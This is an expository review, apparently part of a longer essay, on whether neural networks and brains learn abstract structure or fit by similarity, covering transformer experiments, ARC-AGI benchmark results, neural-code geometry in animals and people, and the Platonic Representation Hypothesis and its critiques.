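After 50 passes on Rule 150, mean accuracy on the withheld pattern was only 10.6 per cent, whereas guessing would be right half the time. Eight of the 80 runs succeeded and account for nearly all of that mean, so the other 72 must have given the wrong answer almost every time. Similarity to the visible patterns predicts that wrong answer, so the transformers apparently began by relying on similarity. Accuracy on the withheld pattern rose only after accuracy on the visible ones had passed about 85 per cent, probably because until then too many other errors obscured the indirect evidence.

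The more complex rule was easier to complete because more of its patterns remained visible, 24 compared with seven. But Rule D is a less strict test, since similarity can give the right answer for some of its patterns. Always giving the most common answer would score 62.5 per cent on the withheld patterns, about the same as training on single steps achieved.

In another experiment, a transformer had to identify two operations from the numbers in a calculation and then apply the second to a new number. There were seven operations, and Gray withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs from training at a time, but the network still saw each operation in other pairs. For the four pairs that Gray analysed in detail, the network got between 28 and 73 per cent of the withheld calculations right. Nearest-neighbour prediction got none right, and the best similarity method got at most 18 per cent.

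Gray's title overstates the result, because the transformers' training data included the other seven cases of Rule 150 and the later effects of the missing one. In effect, the transformers found the value that best explained the rest of the data. The direct-fit account still doesn't allow for this if closeness means similarity between the inputs as the network receives them. The result is compatible with blind training, since gradient descent found the missing value only because a wrong one increased the loss.

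### New games and open problems

François Chollet, who thinks networks interpolate on a learned manifold, devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles puzzles unlike any it has seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and must produce the result for a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, all solvable by people, that come with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting.

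ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for two set-ups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with an adapted set-up that also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent, but only with the adapted set-up.

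The gap between the set-ups depends largely on whether the model can keep its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had passed the first level of one game on the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. A low score on the official set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot find the rules.

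GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels, so it wasn't winning by trying every option. ARC Prize also observed that it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. Researchers can see at least part of these written rules directly, unlike the rules they try to infer from a network's weights.

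AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that if no single link in a network of points and links is the only connection between two parts, then some collection of closed loops uses every link exactly twice.

These results are hard to explain on a strict direct-fit view, which holds that a network can answer only cases that resemble its training examples. The conjecture was a longstanding open problem, so the model had no accepted proof to imitate. Mathematical texts contain many methods that a proof can reuse, much as a new picture can reuse patches of old ones. But a long proof has to be consistent from beginning to end, because one wrong step can invalidate it.

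### How a defender of direct fit can reply

A defender can say that the new cases resemble old ones in an abstract space that the network has learned. Two games may look different but both involve a key that opens a door, and two proofs in different fields may use the same kind of argument. In a small example from Gray's results, similarity methods could not find the withheld value of Rule 150 from the input cells, but a standard method could read it from the final layer's activity in successful transformers with 94 to 100 per cent accuracy.

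This reply is much weaker than the original claim. Gray traced the answer through the transformer and found that it appeared only after the second layer, so the network had already worked out the rule before closeness became useful. If interpolation succeeds only in a space where training has captured the relevant structure, researchers mainly need to explain how training produced that space. Any explanation based on closeness also requires them to identify the space in advance, which nobody has done for a model that proves theorems.

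Another reply is that the network only suggests possibilities and something else checks them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes such a system. For ARC-AGI-2, it writes and tests programs that might turn an input grid into its output grid. For ARC-AGI-3, it tests possible rules of a game a few actions at a time and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It does not train the network's weights on the test games. It scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. What it learns about a game is in its files and context, so the network might still work by direct fit.

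This reply also fits mathematics, because a proof checker can reject a wrong proof however the network produced it. A network paired with a checker resembles natural selection, in which variation supplies candidates and the environment eliminates most of them. The pairing could also explain how a network that makes only locally plausible suggestions ends up with a globally consistent proof.

However, checking candidates helps only if good ones are common enough to find. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 10³⁴ possible 20-step programs, far too many to test. The network must therefore guide the search towards promising candidates, even in games and problems that are new to it. A defender can attribute this ability to familiarity with many similar searches, but must then explain what makes those searches similar.

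The reply also narrows the direct-fit account to a claim about the network's individual suggestions. Hasson and colleagues can accept this more easily than someone who thinks networks can never go beyond their data, because they had already left open how deliberate reasoning might grow out of direct fit. But they would have to concede that a system built around such a network can find explicit rules, test them and use them in situations its training data did not cover. We cannot tell from scores and finished proofs whether the network's suggestions come from compact rules or from a very large store of examples.

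## What does abstraction look like in the activity of neurons?

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with animals, because a monkey that performs a task well may have learned the task's structure or memorised what to do in each case. They can investigate by comparing the patterns of activity that different situations produce in a population of neurons. Each pattern can be treated as a point in a space where each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate. The arrangement of these points determines what a simple readout can learn from them. In an abstract representation, the population codes a variable in the same way whatever the values of the other variables.

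### Two shapes in two colours

Suppose an animal sees circles and triangles in red and blue. The table shows two ways its neurons could represent the four combinations.

| Combination | Square code (two neurons) | Separate code (four neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red triangle | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue triangle | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

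In the square code, one neuron responds to triangles and the other to blue, so the four combinations of shape and color are the corners of a square. In the separate code, each combination has its own neuron.

The parallelism score measures whether the direction from circle to triangle is the same for both colours. In the square code, this direction is (1, 0) for both red and blue, so the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1. In the separate code, the direction is (−1, 1, 0, 0) for red and (0, 0, −1, 1) for blue. These directions are at right angles, so the cosine is 0.

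Cross-condition generalisation measures how well a linear readout works on conditions it was not trained on. In the square code, a readout trained on red shapes learns to answer "triangle" when the first neuron's activity is above a half, and this rule also works for blue shapes. In the separate code, it learns to compare the first two neurons. Both neurons are silent for blue shapes, so the readout can only guess. An ordinary decoding test would not reveal this difference, because it trains the readout on all four conditions and tests it on new trials from the same four.

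The advantage of the separate code is that a linear readout can divide its four points in any way. This includes the exclusive-or (XOR) division, which puts red circles and blue triangles in one group and red triangles and blue circles in the other. A linear readout cannot make this division on the square, where each group is a pair of opposite corners. Its scores for one pair always add up to the same total as its scores for the other, so it cannot put both corners of one pair above a threshold and both corners of the other below it. Researchers measure this flexibility with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear readouts over all the ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups.

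Intermediate codes can offer much of both advantages. Let s be 1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle, let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let three neurons have the activities

(s, c, k × s × c)

measured from their average. The third neuron responds to the XOR of shape and colour, and k sets how strongly. The cosine between the two shape directions is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). With k = 0 the points form a square. With k = 1 they are all equally far apart, as in the separate code. With k = 0.5 the cosine is still 0.6, and a readout can get XOR from the third neuron.

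How well the shape readout transfers then depends on noise. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an approximate formula for its error on blue shapes, provided its threshold is midway between the blue circle and the blue triangle:

error ≈ Φ(−αd/2σ)

Here α is the cosine, d the distance between the two blue points, σ the noise along the readout's direction, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. When d is four times σ, the error is about 2 per cent if the cosine is 1, 12 per cent if it is 0.6, and 50 per cent if it is 0.

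Real neurons seldom respond to only one variable. This doesn't affect either measure, because rotating the square makes each neuron respond to a mixture of shape and colour but leaves the angles and distances between the points unchanged.

### Context in the monkey brain

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) applied these measures to two monkeys doing a task with a hidden variable. On each trial a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images and only avoided a time-out for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning, and whether a correct response earned a drink also changed for two of the images. These two sets of rules are the two contexts, and nothing on the screen showed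 which one applied in the trials that the researchers analysed.

The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong. After that, they did better than chance even on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they were not relearning each image separately.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Testing all 35 partly answers Hasson and colleagues' complaint that experimenters find the variables they look for. Just before the neurons reacted to a new image, linear readouts could decode most of the 35 splits in all three areas, but very few splits passed the cross-condition test. Context and whether the previous trial had been rewarded scored highest. The previous action also passed in the two prefrontal areas but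 not in the hippocampus, although a linear readout could decode it there.

As a control, Bernardi and colleagues built artificial datasets with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, the three-dimensional version of the square code. They adjusted the lengths of the box's sides to match the cross-condition scores of the real neurons. The real recordings had higher shattering dimensionality than any of these datasets, so the brain's code was closer to the intermediate kind.

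The geometry also changed within a trial. After the image appeared, a readout could still decode the context from one of the prefrontal areas with about 90 per cent accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation there fell to chance. To choose a response, the monkey must combine the context with the image, which requires the kind of mixing shown by the third neuron in the example above.

The link between abstraction and behaviour is weaker than it first appears. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for context was lower by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding also fell, by 5 to 7 points. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures because the fall in ordinary decoding was not significant, but its estimates were noisier. The monkeys may therefore have had less information about the context on those trials,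 whatever its format.

Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that the conditions in the cross-condition test were new only to the readout. The monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times, and they could have made the same inferences using a large table of possible trial sequences.

### How the code changes with learning

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded neural activity in two macaques from their first day on a new task. A colour appeared on the screen, followed by a shape. Blue squares and green diamonds led to a reward, while blue diamonds and green squares did not, so the reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The monkeys only had to keep looking at the screen. As they learned, they looked away early more often on trials that would not be rewarded.

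At first, readouts could decode colour, shape and XOR from the 376 prefrontal neurons, whose preferences looked like random mixtures of the three. Over the following weeks, colour and shape became harder to decode, as did the shape's width, which never affected the reward. XOR remained just as easy to decode. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the neurons' preferences moved towards a pattern in which most neurons respond only to XOR. Older recordings from a different task showed a similar shift.

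Activity that appears to represent XOR here could just reflect the monkey's expectation of a drink. Wójcik and colleagues therefore introduced a second pair of colours, pink and khaki, which followed the same rule as blue and green. They examined the activity after the colour appeared but before the shape did, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming. The table shows how well a neuron's preference with the old colours predicted its preference with the new ones.

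| Variable | Correlation early in learning | Correlation late in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Which shape the colour pairs with reward | −0.15 | 0.37 |
| Shape (after it appears) | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Neither early correlation differed reliably from zero. Ordinary decoding of these two variables did not change over the same period, so the neurons carried the information from the beginning and learning changed its format. By the end, a readout trained on one pair of colours worked almost as well on the other pair. But the electrodes moved between sessions, so the early and late figures come from different neurons.

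The monkeys also learned to avoid unrewarded trials sooner with the new colours than they had with the old ones. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit in rats. Five rats learned to seek a reward only when an odour differed from the one before it. This took nine or ten sessions with the first eight odours, but with eight new odours the rats reached 80 per cent accuracy in a single session. The share of recorded neurons that distinguished matching from non-matching odours rose from under 5 per cent to 25 per cent, and stayed high with the new odours.

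The researchers then changed the rule, so that four of the odours always led to a reward and the other four never did. Some neurons still responded according to the old rule, and the rats in which this activity was stronger learned the new rule faster. When the researchers suppressed activity in the same brain area while rats learned the first rule, the rats were later slower to learn the second. The monkey studies lack a causal intervention of this kind. However, because the intervention suppressed the whole area, it cannot show that the geometry of the code affected learning.

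### Recordings and scans in people

Courellis and colleagues found in 2024 that disordered patterns of activity in people's brains became regular and geometric during learning, and that this change accompanied the ability to draw inferences. They saw these structures only in the hippocampus, not in the amygdala or the frontal areas they recorded, according to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute. Bernardi and colleagues did find abstract codes in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, but their monkeys had practised the task until their performance was stable.

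Time may be part of the explanation. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026) taught 23 people how 17 objects were linked in two networks. The networks had the same layout but placed the objects differently, so a ring in one might occupy the position of a bed in the other. The researchers then used brain scans to look for regions where the response to an object was weaker if the previous object had occupied a nearby position in the other network. Such a region represents positions separately from the objects in them. They found one in the medial prefrontal cortex, but the effect emerged only in the second scanning session, between a day and a week after the first. Scans measure the combined activity of many neurons, so this evidence is less direct than recordings from single cells.

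In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026) found that activity patterns next to the hippocampus carried over between networks of pictures that shared a hexagonal layout, even when the networks differed in size and pictures. They found no clear evidence of this for networks made of clusters, though they suggest that the experiment's design may explain this. *Domain-specific representation of social inference by neurons*, by Cao, Dubois and colleagues, describes a code in the human amygdala and hippocampus that, as the title indicates, is tied to particular kinds of stimulus.

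### Equal scores, different codes

The geometry of the neural code can differ between animals that do a task equally well. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) analysed prefrontal recordings from two monkeys that had to look at one of two targets. A cue signalled whether to repeat their previous choice or switch.

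| Rule | Rectangular cue | Square cue |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Vertical grey rectangle | Yellow square |
| Shift | Horizontal grey rectangle | Purple square |

A monkey could memorise what each of the four cues meant, or it could group them by rule. The two monkeys were almost equally accurate, but while the cue was on the screen, one monkey's neurons encoded the cue's shape abstractly but not the rule, and the other's did the reverse. The first monkey's code also had higher shattering dimensionality, as one would expect if that monkey had memorised each cue separately.

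This led Fascianelli and colleagues to re-examine the monkeys' behaviour. The visual monkey's reaction times depended on the shape of the cue, while the other monkey's depended on the rule. These differences were small but consistent with the neural recordings. The researchers also compared neurons from matching sites in the two monkeys, and the neural differences remained. However, two animals are a very small sample, and the visual monkey's neurons did develop an abstract code for the rule later in each trial, after the cue had disappeared.

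To find out where such differences might come from, the researchers trained 80 recurrent networks on the same task. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights and sequences of trials. Training stopped when a network got 90 per cent of its completed trials right, which took some networks tens of thousands of trials and others hundreds of thousands. Networks that finished quickly tended to show better cross-condition generalisation for shape than for the rule, while slower ones tended to show the reverse. The correlation between training length and the advantage of shape over rule was −0.48. The networks' reaction times followed the same pattern as the monkeys'.

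The quick networks had an abstract code for shape because their input already had separate units for shape and colour, and they reached the target before training removed this separation. An abstract code may therefore be left over from the input rather than learned, in which case it is weak evidence about whether the network has found the structure of its task.

### When training produces abstract codes

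Training a network on several tasks at once can produce an abstract code. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network on images of the digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two equal groups. In the last hidden layer, a linear readout could decode all 35 almost perfectly, but only the two divisions used in training passed the cross-condition test for abstraction.

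In a considerable fraction of runs, a network that learned the monkeys' task by trial and error developed an abstract code for the context in its last layer, even though the context was not explicit in its input or output.

Yang and colleagues derived how an abstract code grows during training. They began with a network that has one hidden layer and no nonlinear step, trained on two shapes in two colours. Let ν be the ratio of the strength of a code's XOR part to that of its shape part. In the three-neuron example above, ν is k², and the cosine is α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). This ratio is νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the correct answers that the network trains on. After long training, the ratio in the hidden layer is √(νₓν_y).

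Suppose the inputs use the separate code, so that νₓ is 1 and their cosine is 0. If the network has to report shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the hidden layer ends with a cosine of 1. If the correct answers also contain some XOR, so that ν_y is 0.25 and their cosine is 0.6, the hidden layer ends with a cosine of 0.33.

More layers bring the code closer to that of the correct answers. With L hidden layers, the final ratio in the last one is

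ν = νₓ^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1))

In the example, the cosine is 0.48 with three hidden layers and 0.55 with nine, and it approaches 0.6 as the number of layers increases. Extra layers make the final code more abstract here only because the answers are more abstract than the inputs. If the inputs were more abstract than the answers, extra layers would make the final code less abstract.

The cosine can rise above its final value during training and then fall back. When the starting weights are very small, each part of the code at first grows exponentially, at a rate set by its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the answers. In the example, shape's growth rate is four times XOR's, so the code soon becomes almost perfectly abstract. Growth then slows, XOR catches up, and the cosine falls towards its final value. Smaller starting weights make the nearly perfect stage last longer,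 and training may well stop before it ends. When the starting weights are so large that features hardly change, the cosine never exceeds its final value.

Yang and colleagues proved that, for two common types of nonlinear unit and very wide layers, the nonlinear step never moves the cosine further from 0. With ReLU-like units, the final code also depends more on the inputs and less on the answers. They then tested Gemma 4, a language model with openly available weights, on 18 concepts such as the change from an English word to its Spanish equivalent. Removing one nonlinear step just before the measurement made the codes for all 18 concepts more abstract, but improved the accuracy of readouts on new cases by only about one percentage point on average.

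The exact solutions depend on strong simplifications, including a readout that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Representations in small image networks that break these assumptions still became more abstract with depth and with smaller starting weights. Yang and colleagues found that two concepts, whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs, were represented more abstractly in a late stage of the macaque visual system than in an earlier one. This fits the theory, but many other theories also predict that later visual areas depend less on the details of an image.

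### High-dimensional codes and the two accounts

Hasson and colleagues listed a high-dimensional code among the conditions for direct fit, and the recordings show one. The populations that Bernardi and colleagues studied could support most of the 35 classifications, though only a few were useful in the task. Wójcik and colleagues found the same kind of code at the start of learning, before the monkeys knew which variables mattered. A population like this can quickly learn to respond differently to almost any set of cases, much as a network can memorise random labels.

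Different measures can give different dimensionalities for the same code. If k is 0.1 in the three-neuron example, the third neuron accounts for only half a per cent of the variation, so counting the main directions of variation would give two dimensions. But if the noise is small enough, a readout can still get XOR from that neuron, and the shattering dimensionality is at its maximum. Bernardi and colleagues found this discrepancy in their data. They also point out that studies of the visual cortex usually test one classification at a time, such as cars against everything else, and seldom examine how the code arranges features irrelevant to that classification. Evidence that visual areas make objects easy to classify is therefore not enough to determine whether their codes are abstract, high-dimensional or both.

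The structure-learning account is better supported by how neural codes change during learning. As Wójcik and colleagues' monkeys learned, their prefrontal cortex encoded useless variables less strongly and came to encode the useful ones in a format that carried over to new colours. But the exact solutions show that blind training can produce such a format without any preference for rules, as long as the inputs or the correct answers already have that structure. Hasson and colleagues could therefore regard the abstract code as a by-product of the task, though one that makes new cases easier to handle for any system that uses it.

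Prediction by closeness can also produce cross-condition generalisation. In the square code, a blue triangle is at distance 1 from the red triangle and 1.41 from the red circle, so a nearest-neighbour method that has only seen the red shapes classifies it correctly. In the separate code, the blue triangle is equally far from both, so the method cannot choose between them. As with Vafa and colleagues' orbits, prediction by closeness works if the coordinates are suitable.

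*Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* describes two explanations of how someone who has learned that A goes with B and B with C can infer a link between A and C. The brain may store the two episodes separately and link them only when needed, or it may combine them as it learns. Separate storage is closer to direct fit, while combining the episodes is more consistent with an abstract code.

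A stricter test would withhold a case that a nearest-neighbour method would misclassify, as Gray did with cellular automata. Suppose the two colours are twice as far apart in the code as the two shapes, and an animal has learned about every combination except the blue triangle. The nearest known case is the blue circle, at distance 1, while the red triangle is at distance 2. A nearest-neighbour method would therefore classify the blue triangle as a circle, but a linear readout would classify it as a triangle. Bernardi and colleagues propose an experiment that could be adapted for this test. Monkeys would learn to associate a new cue with three of the four images in each context, and the researchers would then observe their first response when the cue appears with the fourth.

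## Do different networks and brains arrive at the same representations?

Researchers can test what a single animal or network has learned by withholding a case, but they can also compare many learners. If training finds variables that exist in the world, networks with different designs, tasks and data should represent the same things similarly. If each network mainly fits its own sample, its representations should depend more on that sample. The answer so far depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

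### Global and local similarity

The units of two networks rarely correspond one to one, and the networks may have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore usually compare relations between inputs. They record the activity that the same set of inputs produces in each network, then calculate how far apart the activity patterns are within each network. A global measure uses the distances between all pairs of inputs, while a local measure uses only which inputs are each input's nearest neighbors.

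Suppose two networks represent six things by positions on a line.

| | Robin | Sparrow | Bus | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a global measure from neuroscience, ranks the 15 distances within each network and correlates the two rankings. Here the correlation is near zero because the birds are close to the vehicles in network A and far from them in network B.

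The mutual nearest-neighbour score is a local measure. For each input i it is

sᵢ = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of k inputs closest to i in each network, and the bars count the members that the two sets share. The final score is the average over all inputs. With k = 1, the score in this example is a perfect 1, since the robin's nearest neighbour is the sparrow in both networks, and the other pairs match too.

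Another global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most. All three measures can also compare an image network with a language model. Researchers give the image network pictures and the language model their captions, and treat each picture and its caption as the same input.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, task or type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Huh and colleagues likewise treat pictures and texts as different projections of one world, and they expect larger networks with more data to recover more of that world.

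Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, grouped by how many new visual tasks each could handle. The most capable models had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more from one another. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, checking how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, but chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 indicates weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

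They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks favour simple fits. They also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. A contrastive learner trains to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, its representations f satisfy, apart from a constant,

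f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together. If two things occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the product of their representations is log 8, or about 2.1. Now suppose every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence. Any two pictures would then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences, so an image network and a text network would learn the same similarities. Colours provide a real example. An arrangement of colours based on which ones occur together in photographs resembles the arrangement in language models, and both resemble human colour perception.

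Convergence between networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text would favour the structure-learning account. Closeness between pixels has nothing to do with closeness between words, so neither network could have taken the shared arrangement directly from the form of its input. But in this derivation, the two networks share a record of how often things occur together, which need not be a compact rule. Hasson and colleagues already assume that the world has stable structure and that a good code places similar things close together, so they could accept this kind of convergence without accepting that networks learn rules.

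The assumption of one picture per sentence also fails for real pictures and texts. A caption omits most of what a photograph contains, and it is hard to imagine a photograph equivalent to "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect alignment to be limited by how much information the two sources share.

### How width and depth inflate the scores

A shared design can make networks' representations similar before they have processed any data, so high similarity does not always come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones.

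Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two further sources of misleading similarity. The first is width, the number of units in a layer. If two networks have d_A and d_B units with independent random activity, and researchers measure them on n inputs, the total squared overlap between their units averages

d_A × d_B / (n − 1)

Each chance overlap is small, but wide networks have many. With 1,024 random units in each network and 1,024 inputs, CKA is about 0.5 even though the networks are unrelated. With 8,192 units each, the upper end of the range in the Platonic comparisons, it is about 0.89. The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1), which is just under 0.01 here and does not depend on width.

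Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Since more capable models are usually wider and deeper, their scores can rise with capability for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

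Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score goes when no real relation exists:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat with new shuffles, for example 200 times.
4. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of these scores exceed.
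5. Convert the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ.

For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose steadily with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. In the six-item example, every capable network would place the robin next to the sparrow, but the birds as a group could be anywhere. A correlation of 0.45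 is still positive, so the result removes most of the evidence for global convergence without disproving it.

### How fine the agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how local the surviving agreement is. In a collection of only 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent and may have little in common beyond a broad category. For a photograph of a car, both networks may pick out the only other cars available. In a larger collection, the image network may find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make, so their choices no longer match even though both are sensible.

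Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million pictures and captions while keeping k at 10. The score between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that processed the same type of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection does not reduce all scores this much. When k was set to 1 per cent of the collection, the score for pictures and text remained stable as the collection grew. Image networks and language models therefore form similar broad groups but arrange the items within them differently.

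Missing details in the captions explain only part of this. Longer descriptions of each picture improved alignment at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Similarity rankings within a category were still nearly the same across language models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The fine structure is thus consistent within each type of network but differs between pictures and text.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend towards greater alignment. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) traced part of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. With careful human descriptions, alignment correlated at 0.66 with scores on a test of general knowledge across 21 language models, and cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59.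 Alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematical word problems. The alignment scores between pictures and text exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same type. This study also used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, so its results restore the trend for broad groups but do not resolve the objection about fine structure.

Networks whose representations have similar distances between items may still use them differently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used causal interventions to test whether networks use their representations in the same way. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to fit a rotation that maps one network's directions onto another's while preserving the angles between them.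 With this rotation, they transferred the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions from a language model trained only on text to a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added the result to the second model's activity for a photograph of a dog, the model reported an elephant.

The second model had trained on pictures with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. A rotation fitted on fewer than 600 class names also worked in both directions for classes not used to fit it. Preserving angles between classes requires more than matching neighbours, so this result is better evidence of shared global structure than the corrected CKA scores. However, the test used the names of whole categories, and Koepke and colleagues also found the most agreement at that level.

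### Why hard tasks may have few solutions

Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on captions learn different tasks. Two networks that learn the same task should match much more closely, according to a mathematical argument. The argument starts from what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways, so any two solutions must be more alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned a version of this principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

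Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. Weak alignment seems much easier to achieve because it allows any mixing of units, but the nonlinear step between layers limits how much mixing is possible.

Suppose two units in network A have totals z₁ and z₂, and the corresponding units in network B have totals z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The layers are weakly aligned because we can calculate either pair from the other. The table shows what happens to two inputs when each unit turns negative totals into zero.

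| Input | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Second | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) | (0, 0) |

After this step, network B still distinguishes the inputs but network A does not, so no map from A to B exists. Two networks can be weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinear step only if their units switch on and off at the same places, which makes the networks strongly aligned.

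This applies only to units that the network uses. A unit of this kind is used if its total is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its activity a weight other than zero. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units with which a layer can support a good enough solution. If a layer has d units and is weakly aligned with its counterpart before and after the nonlinear step, then

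share of units that match ≥ m/d

If a task requires at least 80 of the 100 units in a layer, at least 80 per cent of the units must match, but an easy task that requires only five units guarantees very little matching.

A second theorem explains why the layers would be weakly aligned. Each value in the last layer is a sum of bent functions, one for each unit in the layer before. If two networks produce the same sums for every input, the bends must generally come from matching units, provided neither network has redundant ones. The two networks are then strongly aligned at that earlier layer, and the same argument applies to the layer before it. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Researchers have observed a similar pattern in image networks trained from different random starts. The networks are close to linear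 alignment before each nonlinear step, move apart after it, and come together again in the next layer.

Real networks match only approximately, and the guarantee weakens quickly with distance from the last layer. If a mismatch can double at each step back, it can be 32 times as large after five steps, and the theorem's error term, which depends on the square of the mismatch, is 1,024 times as large. Nobody has yet calculated the actual growth factors for standard networks.

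The theorem also requires minimal networks, which have no redundant units, so it seems not to apply to overparameterised ones. Yamins and Nayebi reply that m should be compared with the width of a layer, d, not with the number of weights. They think m/d is often moderate or high, because language models keep improving as they get larger and so must be using their extra units. This evidence is indirect, and they propose measuring the ratio by removing units or retraining narrower networks. For brains, they can only speculate that saving energy favours minimal solutions. Training might also lead networks towards the rare exceptions, although they see no reason to expect this.

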